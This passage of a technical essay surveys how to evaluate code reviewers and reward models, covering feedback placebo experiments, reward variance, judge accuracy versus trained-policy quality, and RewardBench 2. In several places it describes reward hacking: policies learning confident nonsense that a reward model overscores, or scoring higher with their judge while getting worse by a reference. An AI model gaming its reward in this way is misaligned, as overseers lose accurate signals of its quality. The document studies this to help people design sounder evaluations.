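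When told to address only the issues it was confident about, Sonnet made smaller changes and no longer produced its worst regressions. The instruction had little effect on Opus. A review method can therefore look harmful with one reviser and harmless with another. A team that plans to change its reviser should test each reviewer with more than one reviser, just as it would cross authors with reviewers.

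The hidden tests also missed some benefits. In one task, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup every time somebody asked for its version number. The revision fixed this, but the score didn't change.

### Feedback and a placebo

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tests which parts of feedback help a model repair its own code. The feedback came from running tests, not from a reviewer, but the experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

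The study used three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It covered 290 pairs of a model and a programming task where the model's eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. In each condition, the model got four more attempts. A pair counted as solved if at least one of these attempts passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved |
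| --- | --- |
| Nothing, so it started again | 26 |
| Its failed code and up to six test cases that the code had failed | 26 |
| Up to six failed test cases, without the code | 15 |
| Its failed code and generic advice in the same format | 11 |
| Its failed code alone | 8 |

The generic advice is a *placebo* with the same layout and number of points as the real feedback but nothing specific to the task. 22 pairs were solved with the real feedback but not with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not with the real feedback (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). This suggests that the content of the feedback helped, not just the extra text. However, the placebo did better than the real feedback in a separate sample of 60 pairs.

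The models did as well when they discarded the failed code and started again as when they received test results. Comparing only the second and last rows, between which the number of solved pairs more than triples, would therefore overstate the benefit of test results. Showing the models only their failed code was worse than having them start again (25 pairs against 7, p = 0.002). They may have stuck too closely to their earlier mistakes, although the prompts with code were also about three times as long.

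The prompts with failed code also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one. İşcan tested this instruction without any code and found no clear effect.

Feedback and a fresh start tied at 26, but they may not be equally good in general, because the models were very small and the study included only tasks they had repeatedly failed. A stronger model might make better use of feedback. The tie is still a good reason to add another branch to the design, in which the author discards the draft and gets the same number of attempts as the reviser.

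### Training against a reviewer

Revision changes one piece of work at a time, while training changes the model that produces the work. In a common form of training, a language model called the *policy* writes answers and a *reward model* acts as the reviewer by scoring them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on stored answers, which is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score.

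This accuracy can mislead because the policy's answers change during training. Developers usually add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original policy. If training could optimise this combined objective perfectly, the result would be

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score/λ)

Suppose 69% of the original answers are poor and score 0, 30% are good and score 1, and 1% are confident nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores 1.5. With λ = 0.1, training raises the share of nonsense from 1% to 83%. Developers often stop training early, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

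*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor guide if its scores are too close together.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers, X, Y and Z, listed from best to worst. Reward model P scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model Q scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so it wrongly ranks Z above Y. If the policy is a simple one with a separate adjustable number for each answer, training initially raises X's number in proportion to X's probability times the difference between X's score and the average score. That difference is 0.01 under P and 0.43 under Q, so X's number initially rises 43 times as fast under Q.

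Multiplying all of P's scores by a constant would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But even on a common scale, a reward model can spread its scores widely over stored answers and still give nearly the same score to everything a particular policy is likely to write. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers.

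They proved a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount. The bound grows as the reward variance shrinks, in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10, other things being equal. For simple policies like the one above, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. This can happen because the inaccurate model can still give one very good answer a much higher score than all the others.

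Their experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Another reward model supplied the "true" quality scores in place of human judgements. The table shows four of the scoring methods:

| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on stored answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 63.0% | 66.0% |
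| Reward model trained on stored answers | 0.314 | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with scores moved closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the last row improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training data, a learned reward model did better than the true scores. With longer training, progress under learned reward models levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall.

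Across the reward models in this experiment, the improvement in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the researchers deliberately including a perfectly accurate model with low variance, and they note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

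The first two rows of the table also show that the choice of stored answers can reverse a ranking before any training. The reward model trained on stored answers is 13 points more accurate on those answers but 7 points less accurate on the policy's own. An experimenter can reduce this problem by building the fixed set from answers written by the policy the reviewer will help train.

Yes-or-no reviewers can also give too little signal. The coding system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* promotes reviewers based on a fixed set of labelled patches. During one search, three successive replacements raised the reviewer's score from 0.03 to 0.22, and the last reviewer scored 0.48. But every reviewer before the last accepted nearly every patch the search produced, so their verdicts did little to guide it.

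Some reviewer mistakes can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, because it rarely tries the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this.

They used this idea to develop versions of accuracy that ignore some harmless mistakes, then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measures usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

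### More accurate judges and weaker policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared judges on stored stories, then used the same judges to train models to write stories.

The researchers first trained a large reference judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned to name the better story immediately, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often on stored stories.

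The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Every ten steps, the reference judge compared the policy's new stories with others. The researchers converted its choices into *Elo ratings*, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

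The table shows how far the best rating reached with an answer-only judge exceeded the best rating reached with a thinking judge of the same size:

| Policy size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
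| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate type of judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals don't cover the variation between training runs, since each curve comes from a single run.

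One training run shows a policy improving in its judge's opinion while getting worse by the reference. Between steps 320 and 460, the rating from the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales aren't comparable, but the directions are.)

The two types of judge differed both in training method and in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Another test avoids this problem by comparing versions of one thinking judge saved at different points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy on stored stories produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

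A more serious limitation is that the reference judge is an answer-only model from the same family as the other answer-only judges, and may share their preferences. Raychev and colleagues had another model from that family compare 80 pairs of stories by the best policies. It chose the answer-only story in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 42–63%), which neither confirms nor refutes the main result. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy also began with the same line, despite the high ratings.

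The result shows that the order of the judges on stored work can differ from their order in training, even when the same reference supplies both the labels and the final ratings. It doesn't establish that people would prefer the stories from the policies trained by less accurate judges.

Large differences in judge accuracy still seemed to matter. Training the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge raised its accuracy on stored stories from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the best rating of a policy trained with it rose from 542 to 803. But the policy trained with the improved judge later declined, and by step 460 it had fallen behind the policy trained with the original judge.

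### What fixed sets predict well

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with many more reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The paper tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in two settings.

In *best-of-N selection*, a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. This task is close to what the benchmark measures, since the policy doesn't change and the reward model only chooses among finished answers. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, however close together its scores are.

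Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies from the same starting point. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

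Accepting or rejecting finished patches is much like best-of-N selection, so results from a fixed set should carry over fairly well to similar patches. Those results are a weaker guide when the reviewer's comments direct a revision or its verdicts train a model. The debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues has the same limitation, since they didn't test their judges' labels in training.

### Using both kinds of experiment

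Experiments on fixed sets are repeatable and easy to interpret, and a team can test a new reviewer on last month's candidates without collecting or labelling new work. Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, had to train 16 policies to make eight comparisons, and still had only one run for each.

End-to-end trials measure the result the team wants, such as working code or a better model, but they mix the reviewer's effect with those of the author and the reviser. If B's branch ends with better code than A's, B may have found more important faults, written clearer comments, or written comments that the reviser mostly ignored.

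A team can combine the two approaches in this order:

1. Test all the reviewers on a fixed set made from the kind of work they will review. Drop those that are clearly worse on both catches and false alarms, and those that accept or reject nearly everything. Keep reviewers whose scores are close.
2. If somebody will revise the work, run a branching experiment with the remaining reviewers and the intended reviser. Include the branch without useful feedback and the branch that starts again.
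3. If the verdicts will train a model, run several short training runs with each remaining reviewer. Grade the results with tests or human judgements that had no part in the training.
4. Collect new work from the revised or trained author, label it, and test the reviewers on it again. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen sharply may have taught the author to make mistakes that it can't see.

If reviewer A won on the fixed set, the team should still switch to reviewer B for use with revision if B's branch ends with more correct work than A's and the difference is larger than chance would explain. This comparison needs the intended reviser, a realistic base rate and a similar budget for both branches. If neither branch beats revision without useful feedback, the team has no evidence that either review improves the code.

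The team should switch to B for training if the models trained with B consistently get better independent grades than those trained with A. If A gives a higher score to the model trained with A, that is no reason to keep A, because a model that had learned to exploit A's mistakes would also get a higher score from A.
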